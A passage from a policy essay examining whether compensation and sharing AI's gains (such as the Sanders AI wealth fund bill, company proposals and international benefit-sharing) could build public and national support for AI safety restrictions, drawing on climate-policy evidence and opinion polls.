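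The party did no better in towns with a larger share of miners, so payments to individual miners probably don't explain the result. The promise of investment in the whole town may have mattered more. The researchers could not test this directly, but several of the 11 negotiators and local observers they interviewed stressed the regions' future as well as the lost jobs.

Spain was also an unusually easy case. The mines depended on subsidies, and an EU decision allowed uncompetitive mines to keep receiving aid only if they closed by the end of 2018. Unions and companies therefore had little to gain by resisting, and the government could present itself as helping miners through a closure that was coming anyway. The industry was also small enough that the state could afford generous compensation.

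### When an offer of money halved support

Offering to pay residents of a possible Swiss nuclear waste site made them less willing to accept it, although economists would normally expect payment to increase acceptance or at worst make no difference. In 1993, the Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept the repository, then asked again, adding that the Swiss parliament would pay every resident. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) gives the results from their 1997 paper, *The Cost of Price Incentives*. Acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% among 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in a second survey of 206 people.

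In the larger survey, about 155 people accepted the repository when nobody mentioned money and about 75 accepted it with payment, so at least 80 must have withdrawn their consent after hearing that they would be paid.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that money can crowd out civic duty. A resident may reason that the waste has to go somewhere and that the village ought to do its part. An offer of money makes the resident see the decision as a sale and ask whether the price is high enough. People may also feel that the government is trying to bribe them, and turn the offer down to show that they can't be bought.

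There are two less flattering explanations: a generous offer might have made the site seem more dangerous, or residents might have refused in the hope of a better offer. If they were bargaining, larger offers should have won over more of them, but Solving for Pattern reports that the amount made no difference. The fear of hidden danger is harder to rule out, because a larger offer could both alarm people more and tempt them more.

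A real payment might have tempted more residents than the hypothetical one they were asked about. Cash for individuals may also be the form of compensation least likely to win support. Bolet and colleagues cite research in which people found in-kind benefits and community investments more appropriate than cash, and less like a bribe.

### Why workers doubt promised help

Even a well-designed offer fails if people don't think it will be honoured. The political scientists Alexander Gazmararian and Dustin Tingley argue in *Uncertain Futures* (2023) that this is a main obstacle to climate policy in the United States. For example, President Obama could not get a climate law through the Senate, so he used a regulation to limit power-plant emissions in 2015. Within two years, President Trump had ordered officials to begin scrapping it. A miner who hears one president promise a new industry therefore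 has reason to wonder whether the next will keep that promise.

In *Asking People, Communities, and Companies*, a chapter of that book, Gazmararian and Tingley describe asking 3,018 Americans what would happen to a promised ten-year federal investment in their area. Only 29% were certain it would continue. The other 71% includes people who were unsure, so fewer than 71% expected the government to break its promise. Just 11% said the government had always kept its economic promises to their area, and 38% said it rarely had. Trust in the government was a better predictor than party of whether people believed a promise of climate funding.

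To reach people who seldom answer polls, Gazmararian set up a booth at county fairs in a coal and gas region around southwest Pennsylvania. The fairgoers were more pessimistic than the general public, and so were local politicians. A politician in Arizona said residents had received very little help after a coal-fired plant closed, and another in West Virginia called past efforts to retrain miners "a miserable failure". *Can Credibility Overcome Elite Polarization?* (Hopkins and Sigler, 2024), a review of the book, also traces these communities' scepticism to policymakers who often failed to follow through.

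In a related paper, Tingley and Gazmararian find that governments can reduce these doubts through how they structure assistance. According to *Uncertain Futures*, people trust a law more than a promise the next administration can reverse. They also worry less about a reversal when they learn that most of the country supports helping the affected regions.

Writing compensation into law helps, but doesn't guarantee that it will last. In August 2022, Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised green energy on a large scale. A month later, about half of Americans expected Republicans to try to reverse it, and in July 2025 a Republican Congress cut short many of its tax credits. Money that people have already received is safer, because a later government can rarely take it back.

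### When compensation worked

These cases suggest five conditions for compensation to win support. People have to notice it, and it has to come before they lose anything or vote on the policy. The people affected, or someone they trust, should help to negotiate it. It should be hard for later governments to revoke, and it should not feel like a bribe. The table applies these conditions to the four policies and the Swiss experiment, though some of the entries are judgements.

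| Case | Visible? | Early? | Negotiated? | Hard to revoke? | Free of the feel of a bribe? | Effect on support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's rebate | Poorly at first | Yes | No | No, ended in 2025 | Probably | Almost none |
| Switzerland's rebate | No | Yes | No | Fairly | Probably | Small, once people knew |
| Milan's grants | Yes, to applicants | Mostly not | No | Yes, once paid | Probably | Unclear |
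| Spain's coal agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairly, set in law | Yes | Governing party gained 1.8 points |
| Swiss waste site | Yes | Yes | No | Not tested | No | Acceptance fell by 14 to 26 points |

Only Spain comes close to meeting all five conditions and shows a clear gain in support. This is consistent with the conditions mattering, but one success can't show which of them are necessary. The amount and the target probably matter too. Spain concentrated a large sum on a few places that were about to lose their main industry, while Canada and Switzerland spread their payments over millions of people, most of whom had lost little. The Swiss waste offer was also large and targeted but produced no clear gain, so size and targeting are not enough on their own.

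The waste site also differs from the other cases because the villagers would have been paid to live with a danger. The money for Spain's miners and Milan's drivers was meant to help with losses caused by policies that reduced a danger, and there is nothing shameful about accepting that kind of help.

### Does this apply to AI?

With no long wait or pause on frontier AI to study, the comparison with climate policy has to rest on how the costs differ.

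For ordinary households, the most important difference between a carbon tax and a wait between AI models is visibility. In 2019, a Canadian driver paid about two dollars in carbon charges on each 50-litre tank of petrol. A 90-day wait adds no visible charge. It mostly withholds gains that people haven't had yet, and people generally mind losing what they have more than missing something of equal value. A wait should therefore provoke less anger than a carbon tax that leaves households equally worse off. That advantage would disappear if a rule took away a model that people already use or raised its price.

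It also means a payment to every household would be a strange way to defend a waiting period. Few people would feel a loss from the wait, so the payment would have little to offset, and the Canadian experiment suggests that drawing attention to a rebate can convince people they are losing. Sharing AI's gains with the public may be worthwhile for other reasons, but as compensation for a short wait it could do more harm than good.

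Spain's government had to win over unions because its coal policy abolished their members' jobs. Limits on AI may instead protect some jobs, and unions in those occupations could support the limits without being offered anything.

Doubts about promised help may even strengthen support for limits on AI. In a 2022 survey for *Asking People, Communities, and Companies*, about 70% of Americans expected workers hit by an economic transition to get little or no government help, whether technology or government policy was the cause. For a call-centre worker who doubts that compensation will ever come, slowing AI down is safer than letting it advance with a promise to compensate those it replaces. In coal regions, by contrast, the same doubt makes people resist climate policy. Distrust of government could therefore push workers towards AI limits, contrary to the nothing-to-protect hypothesis, provided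 they trust the government to enforce those limits.

Some workers would still be in the miners' position. A cap on computing power could lead companies to cancel data centres, and electricians and builders would then lose work they were counting on, while towns would lose tax revenue they had planned for. These losses are local and easy to identify, so an agreement like Spain's could work well. It would provide other construction projects for the workers and investment for the towns. The government would have to negotiate it before the data centres were cancelled.

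The best-organised losers would be AI companies and their investors, and the Spanish example is much less encouraging for winning their support. Spain's mining companies signed because they were weak, whereas the leading AI companies are growing fast and can afford to fight a rule for years. Paying them to accept it would be expensive and hard to justify. If the government compensated shareholders in proportion to their losses, most of what households received would go to the richest tenth. It would be cheaper to assure companies that their competitors will have to wait too, and they might settle for that. Amodei wants binding law to provide this assurance.

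Money is also poor compensation for seriously ill people, who may not live to receive a delayed cure. Offering them cash for the delay would probably feel even more like a bribe than the Swiss offer did. Help in kind would suit the loss better. A government could exempt medical research from a restriction, as Amodei's waiting period would, or pay for more work on the treatments that a slowdown might postpone. Patients' organisations could negotiate the terms, as the unions did in Spain, but they would need to do it before the rule took effect, because a patient who dies during the wait cannot be compensated afterwards.

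## Would sharing AI's gains within a country win support for safety measures?

Unlike compensation, benefit-sharing gives people some of AI's gains even if no rule has made them worse off. In 2026, AI companies, a US senator and President Trump all floated such ideas. A share of the gains could give people something to protect, but it could also make them more willing to run risks to get AI sooner. The effect on support for safety measures therefore depends heavily on whether the money comes with a restriction on AI.

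### What the companies have offered

The oldest of these ideas is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would bind itself to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. That would now be over $1 trillion a year, several times the largest annual profit any company has ever made. A company risks little by making this pledge because it will probably never owe anything. For the same reason, the pledge does nothing for a translator who loses work to AI long before profits reach that level.

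Companies may also drop voluntary pledges when keeping them becomes expensive. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019 and dropped the caps when it restructured in 2025.

OpenAI's newer idea is a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public services. The company proposed it in April in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of proposals it calls "early and exploratory". According to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*, AI firms would supply the first money, and the fund would invest it for the long term and pay dividends to Americans. In a passage quoted by Futurism, OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide together how much the firms would supply, so nobody can say when the first payment would arrive or how large it would be. Futurism also objects that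 the scheme would tie the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts.

Anthropic has tied its proposals to how much damage AI does to employment. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) sets out two programmes. The first is mandatory testing of powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The second is economic, and begins with better statistics and incentives to keep people in work, such as wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, the government would move on to long-term income support for much of the workforce. Taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for it.

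Anthropic gives more detail in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026). According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, the framework's main proposal for a labour market like today's, with unemployment around 5%, is a universal capital account. These accounts would give some AI shares to children, young adults and workers exposed to AI, who could withdraw money while changing careers. The accounts could start soon, whereas the income support would begin only after severe and lasting job losses.

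### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, chips for AI or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company, whether or not AI had caused job losses. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 for the fund. An investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. A company with other businesses would have to split off its AI business within 90 days, and the fund would own half of the AI business only.

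Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but companies would also have to give the fund a matching share for every share they issued later, including those they gave to employees. In effect, half of each dollar that new investors put in would belong to the fund. AI companies raise a lot of money from investors to pay for chips and data centres, so the bill might slow them down even if the fund never cast a vote.

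The bill's findings list OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund, which overstates their support. Anthropic had included such funds among ideas for a scenario with dramatic job losses, but said the ideas were not necessarily its own positions. Musk had proposed government cheques. In *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, Munis (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders the public should own shares in AI companies but he could not support a 50% stake. Altman has suggested 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*.

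Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### What would the fund pay?

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that his proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% of its value each year (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). That is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of some 342 million Americans. The table shows how the payment changes under less favourable assumptions.

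| Assumption | Value of the fund | Paid out each year | Per person (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| AI shares fall by half | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $510 |
| Fund holds only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI business | About $1 trillion | $50 billion | $150 |
| Sanders's estimate, but companies pay dividends of only 1% | $7 trillion | $70 billion | $200 |

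The bill bases each year's payout on the average of the fund's monthly values that year. If AI shares halved in the middle of a year, that year's payment would fall by a quarter, to about $770, and the next year's would fall to about $510. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would lose no money it had spent, but a family of four would still receive about $2,000 a year less.

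The third row of the table comes from the People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank that supports the plan. It values half of Anthropic, OpenAI and a company spun off to run Google's Gemini models at over $1 trillion. Chipmakers and data centre owners, which the bill also covers, probably account for most of the gap between that and $7 trillion. Nvidia alone is worth about $5 trillion.

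It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends. But private shareholders would receive half of any dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to get $350 billion. Munis notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are not profitable. Sanders said "We will see what happens" when asked what would happen if they stayed unprofitable.

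The bill also does not guarantee anyone a cheque, because it authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund each year on any mix of direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. Dividends can also vary widely from year to year. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-funded investment fund for decades, and according to figures in the bill, the payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

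If the payments did arrive, they would help poor people far more than the levy hurt them. The bottom half by wealth holds 1.1% of the shares that American households own. If households bore the whole $7 trillion loss in proportion to their shares, people in the bottom half would each lose about $450 once and gain about $1,020 every year. If the payments were $150 a year, they would still gain overall, because the levy would also be much smaller.

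### Ownership and access from the start

Some proposals would share AI's gains before taxes by changing who owns AI or who can use it. Political theorists call this predistribution. Anthropic's capital accounts are one version. Munis reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours another, which would put shares in AI companies into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, Vice President JD Vance wants a stake for workers whose jobs AI changes.

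Shares in a personal account are harder for a later government to take back than a yearly payment, but they also give each owner a reason to watch the share price. A parent whose child's account falls 20% on the day Congress passes an AI pause will easily see what the pause cost.

Sharing AI's gains by giving people access to a public model is unusually compatible with slowing frontier development, as long as the government does not try to compete at the frontier itself. Switzerland has built a public language model, Apertus, with its own researchers and supercomputers. Apertus is well behind the best commercial models, but a school or clinic that finds it good enough would lose nothing from a rule that slowed those models down.

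In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced $1 million for 14 outside projects. One will compare employee ownership, pension funds, social wealth funds and other ways of spreading ownership. The results are due in 2027. Judging by their descriptions, none of the projects will test whether a share in AI changes what people think of safety rules.

### Is any of the money tied to a safety measure?

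A scheme could pay people only while a restriction, such as a waiting period, was in force. Unions or legislators could also refuse to accept a restriction until the money was in place. The table shows whether each of the main proposals links payments to restrictions in either of these ways.

| Scheme | When people would receive something | Link to a safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | After one company earns an unprecedented profit | None |
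| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | Soon, with unemployment near today's level | None |
| Amodei's income support | After large and permanent job losses | None |
| Sanders bill | When Congress votes the money | Same shares carry votes that could block decisions |
| Public AI models | Once a government builds them | None |

None of them makes either payments or restrictions conditional on the other. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls the company's safety and economic frameworks "two sides of the same challenge", but Congress could pass either without the other. The company does connect slowing AI with its economic effects in one place. Windfall Trust reports that Anthropic would support a slowdown if AI displaced workers faster than the economy could adjust, provided that the slowdown bound every firm. Job losses would be the reason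 for that slowdown, and nobody would be paid to accept it.

Sanders comes closest to combining the two. His office says that Americans must be able to "slow it down", and the fund's votes are supposed to give them that power. But the bill requires no test, waiting period or pause, and the payments would go out whether or not the fund restrained anyone.

Almost all of these schemes therefore make AI itself easier to accept. They address the fear that others will take the gains, and leave the danger of catastrophe to other laws. Under some of them, restraining AI would reduce what people receive. Amodei expects fast growth to create the tax base for shared prosperity, so slower growth would leave less to share.

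### How much do people want a share?

Americans like the idea of sharing AI's gains, but it is rarely what they want most. In Fathom's survey, 71% supported a public wealth fund to share the wealth AI generates, fewer than supported more familiar policies such as retraining (84%). Among Fathom's 20 principles, those about equal access and public investment came last. Only 36% called public AI infrastructure "very important", and 40% said the same of cheaper AI for schools and non-profits. Fathom describes this support as "wide but shallow".

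Sanders's plan was almost as popular as Fathom's vaguer fund. In June, Verasight asked 1,690 adults about a law that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund (*What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026). A random half of the respondents read that the idea was Sanders's. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. His name reduced support more among Republicans, from 59% to 48%. The question included no objections, such as the risk to pensions or investment, and a campaign against the bill would certainly raise some.

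Verasight reports that support was largely even across income and education levels, but gives no figures. This is a little surprising, because a payment of $1,000 would add 4% to an income of $25,000 and 0.5% to one of $200,000, so self-interest alone should make poorer people more supportive. Perhaps poorer people doubt that the money would come, or perhaps people of all incomes think the public deserves a share of something built from its writing and art. The question did not mention a payment, so some respondents may not have thought about one.

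An earlier Verasight poll, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), asked 1,000 adults which of seven AI policies they would ask for, and let them choose as many as they liked. The most popular, chosen by 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for everyone. Retraining, easier unemployment benefits and an end to tax breaks for data centres were all within about four points of that, and 17.7% chose a ban on AI. The list didn't include safety tests or waiting periods, so the poll can't show whether people would prefer the dividend to those measures.

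Heavy users of AI are less enthusiastic about sharing its gains. In Fathom's survey, they split 52% to 46% on whether AI companies should have to contribute to public benefit. They are also the most willing to give up governance for speed. A sharing scheme that pleased everyone else might therefore do little to win over heavy users, who have the most to lose from restraint.

### A state that owns AI shares

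The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier think a government would be less likely to restrain AI companies if it owned part of them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, support Senator Bernie Sanders’ aims. But they argue that a state with a large stake would have reason to remove regulations, suppress competition and encourage AI even where it does harm, because all of these would raise the value of its shares. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to public ownership because they expect to gain more from favourable policy than they give up in stock. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by Blueprint for Free Speech, lists safety among the areas where a government with a stake might hesitate to act.

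The objection is even stronger once voters receive cheques. If a pause cut AI share prices by a fifth, a family of four would lose about $820 a year under Sanders's figures. Without the fund, a family that owned no shares might hardly notice the pause. The bill would therefore give a visible financial reason to oppose a pause to the people who otherwise have the least reason to oppose one.

The senator's bill partly addresses this. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares, with no more than four members from one party. The president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members could not own a stake in a covered company, or work for one for five years after leaving the commission. Their goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors they placed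 on company boards could pursue those goals even if this reduced profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

Those are real protections against a commission that cares only about returns, but the commission's power would be limited. With exactly half of the votes, it could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders, but could not pass one that all the others opposed. Training runs seldom need a shareholder vote, so the commission would have to rely on its directors to stop one. In his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders promises a commissioner with expertise in AI safety, but the bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. A former executive of an AI laboratory could qualify after two years away.

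A less obvious clause of the bill, which matters more for safety, bars the commission from using its votes in rival companies to coordinate how they compete. Making every leading laboratory wait 90 days between models might well break that rule, while making only one wait would let the others pull ahead. American Action Forum worries that the fund's directors would coordinate anyway, because they would all have the same goals. For safety, such coordination could be the main advantage of a common owner, since an owner of half of every company gains little when one beats another.

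An industry-wide wait would therefore still need a law, and the commission's independence would not help pass it. Members of Congress would have to vote for the law knowing that it might shrink their constituents' payments.

The People's Policy Project replies that critics of state ownership contradict each other. Some expect the state to chase profits and neglect regulation, while others expect it to overregulate companies. In its view, the result depends on what the officials in charge want. Its examples of control through ownership include President Trump's use of the government's special share in U.S. Steel to keep an Illinois plant open. Acting through ownership can also be quicker than passing legislation, which may take years.

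The reply is right that state owners differ, but most of its examples concern jobs. Keeping a steel plant open pleases voters at once, while delaying an AI model reduces voters' payments to prevent a disaster they may never see. The think tank also observes that Trump shut down Anthropic's Fable model although the government owned none of the company. This shows that a government can restrain AI without ownership, but not whether the same president would have acted with a trillion dollars of public money at stake.

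Both sides cite Norway. Sanders and Schneier write that its wealth fund's stakes in oil companies have not made those companies greener, and that dependence on them has held back Norway's own climate action. The People's Policy Project points out that Norway keeps strategic holdings, such as its 67% stake in the energy company Equinor, separate from its wealth fund, which spreads its investments to earn a return. Norway has taxed carbon emissions from offshore oil production since 1991, but it still produces oil and gas for export. If AI followed this pattern, a state owner might enforce good safety practices at each laboratory but still refuse to slow the industry as a whole.

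Sanders and Schneier would instead raise the money through taxes, perhaps on the energy that data centres use or on the tokens (pieces of text) that AI models process. Governments can come to depend on tax revenue too, as many do on gambling taxes. But taxes on current use have an advantage for safety, because they would bring in about as much during a pause as before it, as people went on using the existing models. Share prices could fall on the day a government announced a pause, because they reflect expected future profits.

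A pause might not lower AI companies' share prices. In the forum discussion *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad* (ScienceMon, 2026), the commenter Matrice Jacobine notes that AI companies lose money because they keep training larger models, and doubts that a pause would hurt them. Investors probably value those companies for what their future models will do, so a long pause would likely hurt them, but a 90-day wait for everyone might not.

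The fund could reduce the conflict of interest by exchanging its AI shares for a broad mix of investments, but it would then lose the votes that Bernie Sanders wants. A government therefore has to choose between influence over the companies and independence from their success. In August, however, Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) for full public ownership of the two companies if investors abandoned them. A government that owned all of a laboratory could run it for purposes other than profit, although taxpayers would have to cover its losses.

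### Money and restrictions in one package

None of the main proposals ties the money to a restriction, so the best evidence on bundling economic benefits with a costly rule comes from climate policy. In a conjoint experiment, Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that climate packages won more support from Americans when they included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee (*Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US*, 2020).

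For AI, how much support a transfer would add to a restriction depends on how popular the restriction already is. In Verasight's second June poll, 89% of respondents wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models, and 69% supported the stock transfer. The reviews are better off on their own, because adding the transfer could win over at most the 11% who did not already support reviews and could put off some of the 31% who did not support the transfer. If people backed the package only when they liked both parts, between 58% and 69% would support it. Among Republicans, 87% wanted reviews and 48% supported the transfer once they knew it was Sanders's.

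Support for a pause has more room to grow if the pause is bundled with a benefit. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 21% preferred a temporary ban to ordinary safety rules. A benefit that won over a quarter of the others would raise support to about 40%, if no existing supporters dropped out. But a pause is the measure most likely to reduce the value of AI shares, so a payment tied to their value would be the wrong benefit to attach.

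Payments would work better if the restriction itself funded them. For example, a government could limit the total computing power that companies may use to train frontier models, auction permits for it and divide the revenue equally among citizens. If companies wanted the permits badly enough, a tighter limit would raise the price proportionally more than it reduced the number sold, and people's payments would go up. People who expect AI's gains to go elsewhere would then have a reason to support restraint. But a complete pause would leave no permits to sell, and so no payments. People would also have to trust the government to pass on the money, and climate rebates often failed to win people over even when the money arrived.

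Bundling can also tie a policy to one party, which can leave it vulnerable when the other party takes power, as the Republican cuts to the Inflation Reduction Act show. AI safety rules have to last through changes of government because the danger will continue whichever party is in power.

### Should safety advocates take up economic grievances?

The debate over what to include in legislation is part of a wider strategic dispute over whether safety advocates should ally with people who are angry about jobs, household bills and billionaires.

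On the forum, Matrice Jacobine argues for joining in because people's more immediate fear is that corporations will dominate them, and if a wealth fund eased that fear, the public debate would have more room for complicated subjects such as the risk of extinction. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, worries that giving everyone a chance to make money from AI might weaken the public's dislike of it, which currently helps the case for regulation. He admits that this sounds suspiciously like accelerationism, by which he seems to mean the view that things should get worse so that change comes sooner. He also guesses that people would go on hating AI even if they made money from it. He suggests comparing the views of people with and without retirement funds, most of which hold some AI shares, but notes that differences in wealth and job security would distort the result.

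The policy analyst Anton Leicht has warned safety advocates against building any popular movement. One reason to agree is that a movement's members decide its demands. People who join because of electricity bills may settle for cheaper electricity. Support for local data centre bans fell sharply when pollsters offered guardrails and help for displaced workers instead. A movement that blames billionaires would also find it harder to keep Republicans, who now support safety tests almost as strongly as Democrats do.

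On the other hand, people are angry about AI's economic effects whether or not safety advocates address that anger. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres largely expresses economic anxieties, and he expects those anxieties to keep surfacing indirectly until governments address them convincingly. If safety advocates say nothing about jobs, politicians who do will write the AI bills, and those bills may not require safety testing.

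*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This somewhat eases the fear of some advocates that talk of jobs would crowd out concern about catastrophe, or the reverse. The experiments did not test whether people would still press for safety rules once their economic demands were met, which is the question that matters most to Leicht's critics and supporters.

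Testing and reporting already have large majorities in both parties, so an alliance with economic campaigners offers little and risks a good deal. Supporters of a long pause may have more to gain from one. They are far from a majority when people can choose ordinary regulation instead, and they would need people who care enough to vote on the issue. Judging by the data centre votes, many of the people who care that much about AI now are angry about what it does to their bills and neighbourhoods.

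## Could sharing AI's gains bring poorer countries into safety agreements?

The Sanders bill would share AI's gains among Americans only. A restriction on frontier AI works better if other countries adopt it too, but most of them have no leading AI company to tax. Some researchers therefore propose offering these countries a share of the gains in return for their cooperation. The offer would have to match what their people and governments want from AI, and voters in rich countries would have to pay for it.

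### Hope and worry across countries

People in Asia and Latin America are more likely than Europeans and North Americans to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and less likely to feel nervous about it, according to Ipsos' 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). The opinion chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses the previous Ipsos survey, from spring 2025. In that survey, more people were excited than nervous about AI products in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore. These countries also had the most trust in their governments to regulate AI responsibly, at 70% or more, compared with 31% in the United States.

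This hope varies more by region than by income. Singapore is richer than almost any Western country, yet its people are among the most hopeful. More than 60% of people in Nigeria, Mexico and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, but so did more than 60% in Japan and South Korea, which are richer. In the US and Canada, about two thirds expected the opposite.

Public opinion also differs among poorer countries. In a 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google, people chose between advancing fields such as science and medicine through AI and protecting industries through regulation. Among 21 countries, support for advancing these fields was highest in Nigeria, at 71%, and lowest in India, at 46%, although the World Bank puts both in the same income category.

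Ipsos recruits most of its respondents online, which in poorer countries over-represents young, educated city dwellers. In an online survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, over 80% of Nigerian employees said they regularly use AI at work, but Stanford HAI cautions that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey that interviewed people face to face in Nigeria and eight other middle-income countries. About a third of Nigerian adults and about half of Kenyan adults said they had heard nothing at all about AI.

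The contrast between hopeful poor countries and nervous rich ones is almost absent from these interviews. The median share of people who were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life was 16% in the middle-income countries and almost the same in the 16 high-income countries. The median share who were mainly concerned was 31% in the middle-income countries and 36% in the high-income ones, but people in poorer countries were also more likely to give no answer (about a quarter of Indians gave none). In Indonesia, one of the most excited countries in the 2025 Ipsos survey, 32% of those interviewed were mainly concerned and 14% were mainly excited.

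Some of the difference comes from the questions, because Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately while Pew makes people weigh one against the other. In the Pew survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 65% who trusted their government in the Ipsos survey, perhaps because some people didn't want to criticise the government to a stranger in a face-to-face interview. But Brazilians, South Africans and Indians also preferred safety to innovation in the seven-country experiment, so a diplomat shouldn't assume that people in poorer countries would object to limits on AI.

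### Why a government might refuse to sign

Poorer countries' governments have their own reasons to stay out of safety agreements. A treaty that capped the computing power for training AI would bind the United States and Kenya equally on paper, but the United States already has leading models, and the cap would make it harder for countries like Kenya to catch up. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that countries with less advanced AI sectors may avoid or circumvent agreements that they think would hold back their own industries. The report also describes a fear of dependence. A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on foreign AI has little influence over how that AI develops, and the supplier's government could demand concessions by threatening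 to cut off access.

A small country also gets most of a treaty's protection without signing. If other countries prevent an AI-made pandemic, its citizens are safer whether or not it helped. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats AI safety as a public good of this kind. Suppose a disaster would cost a country $500 billion, and signing lowers the chance of that disaster by one in 100,000. The added safety is then worth $5 million to the country. If signing also means losing data centres worth $50 million to its economy, it should stay out unless members offer it more than $45 million. The offer has to depend on signing, since a country that would get the benefit anyway has no reason to sign for it.

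Poorer countries have much to lose from unsafe AI. Dennis and colleagues note that the harm could be greater where governments have less money to respond to it. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* argues that AI risks could undo progress in development and threaten the authority of the state. ("Global Majority" means the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most people live.) AI could also take work from countries that compete on cheap labour. A government whose people work in call centres for American companies might welcome a slowdown without being paid, much as the gains-go-elsewhere hypothesis predicts for individuals.

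How much a refusal would harm other countries depends on who refuses. Almost all countries lack the chips and engineers to train a frontier model, and a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips. But a country with cheap energy and many imported chips could rent its data centres to developers who want to escape the rules. A country without such data centres could still refuse to stop chip smuggling or to investigate criminals who misuse AI. It would therefore make sense to offer the most to countries that host large data centres, though these are seldom the poorest countries.

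### Three things to share

Dennis and colleagues divide the possible offers into resources for building AI, access to finished AI systems, and money. For each type, the table lists examples, dangers, and whether the giver could withdraw the benefit if the recipient broke a safety agreement.

| What countries would receive | Examples | Main dangers | Can the giver stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Chips, cloud computing, training for engineers, data, details of how to train models | More people able to build dangerous systems; more competitors in a race | Cloud computing, yes; chips and knowledge, hardly |
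| Access | Subsidised or cheaper subscriptions, models that people can download | Use in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons | Yes, unless people have downloaded the model |
| Proceeds | Foreign aid, a global fund, shares in AI companies, cash | Corruption and broken promises | Future payments only |

Sharing resources would do most for a country's independence, but it also carries the most risk. A team that can train a model for crop diseases has many of the skills and machines it would need for a more dangerous one. Sharing technology could even provoke the race that a safety agreement is meant to prevent. Dennis and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a country too far behind to compete decides to try once the leader's help narrows the gap. But chips that go to Nairobi or Jakarta are not available to the leading companies, so large-scale sharing might slow progress at the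 frontier.

Resources such as chips are also of limited use to a country without engineers, and engineers tend to leave. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were reported to have stayed there in 2022.

Access is easier to provide and control, especially if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the company can block dangerous requests. But in January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Connection is a bigger obstacle than price, since only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

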